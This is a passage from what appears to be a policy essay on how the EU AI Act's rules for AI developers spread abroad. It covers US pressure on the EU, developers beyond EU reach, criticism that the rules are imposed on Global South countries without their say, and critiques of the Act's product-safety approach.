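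A home government can also press the market state to change its rule. If the rule changes, no company has to choose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked relief from American tariffs to reform of the EU's digital rules, according to World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind*. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. It is uncertain how much such pressure contributed to the delay of the high-risk rules, since European companies and politicians wanted a delay too.

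The market state's advantage is that it can reach more developers. The EU can set the same condition for American, Korean and Chinese developers that want European customers, whereas Washington has full power only over companies on US territory. A home government may also be reluctant to burden companies it regards as national champions.

Some developers are beyond the reach of both the EU and the United States. A Chinese laboratory that serves only Chinese customers is subject to China's rules. If it publishes its weights and Europeans download them, the AI Act may apply on paper, but the EU has no sales to stop and perhaps no assets to seize. The United States can do little beyond restricting the laboratory's supply of chips. These developers are significant. The AI Accountability Lab cites reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is comparable with the larger American models. Governments that build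 models for their own armed forces are even harder to regulate, because the same state is both developer and regulator.

### People who had no say

Where the six premises hold, someone in Nairobi will use a model shaped by legislators whom nobody in Kenya elected. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". It argues that the EU imposes high costs on countries that have no voice in its laws, and that European lawmakers give those costs little thought although they know their rules apply abroad. The University of Southampton's *Trump’s EU foreign policy, implicated scholarship and the ‘Brussels Effect’* says the subtitle of Bradford's book, *How the European Union Rules the World*, already suggests overreach.

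ITIF's main evidence comes from Kenya, India, Brazil and South Africa, which all adopted laws modelled on the GDPR. One attraction was the prospect of an "adequacy decision", in which the EU recognises that a country protects data well enough for personal data to flow there freely. None of the four had received one when ITIF wrote. They also had to pay for regulators, and ITIF says that rules requiring data to stay in the country used up scarce data centre capacity.

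A rule that spreads through a shared model places a much smaller burden on Kenya. Its parliament does not have to pass a law, its government does not have to hire inspectors, and Kenyan companies that sell nothing in Europe have no EU obligations. The developer bears the cost, though it may pass some of it on in prices. Most of the EU's duties on models so far concern tests, security and documents, which leave the user in Nairobi with the same model or a safer one. Without those duties, she would still have no vote, because a company in San Francisco would make the decisions.

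This reply is weaker for rules that take something away. If the EU required developers to remove dangerous virology from their training data, a vaccine researcher in Nairobi would also get a model trained without it. Californians and Ohioans can take such a dispute to Congress, but no legislature represents both Europeans and Kenyans. Siegmann and Anderljung advise foreign governments and companies to take part in making EU rules, which is easier for Google than for the Kenyan health ministry. ITIF would rather see countries in the Global South shape AI rules together in their regions. By premise 1, that would also give them more influence over developers, who can ignore one small market more easily than twenty.

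Exporting their rules may not give Europeans what they wanted either. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) expect the AI Act to spread, and they see that as a problem. The Act borrows its method from product safety law, in which officials multiply the likelihood of a harm by its severity. This works for a faulty lift, but it works badly for harms to fundamental rights that are hard to measure or that build up from many small wrongs. The Act's requirements are also abstract, so companies and private standards bodies decide much of what they mean in practice. Almada and Radu fear that countries that copy the Act will copy these gaps, and that the EU will then find it harder to close them by treaty.

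Their criticism applies less to the duties on catastrophic risk. An engineered virus is a physical harm, closer to the dangers that product safety law exists to address, even if nobody can estimate its likelihood well. It can also cross borders, so Europeans have a better claim to regulate the shared model against it than to regulate how a chatbot discusses religion with Kenyans. A legislature that takes the objection seriously can attach rules about contested values to deployment, where developers can confine them to its territory, and keep rules on the training run for dangers that could reach its people from anywhere.
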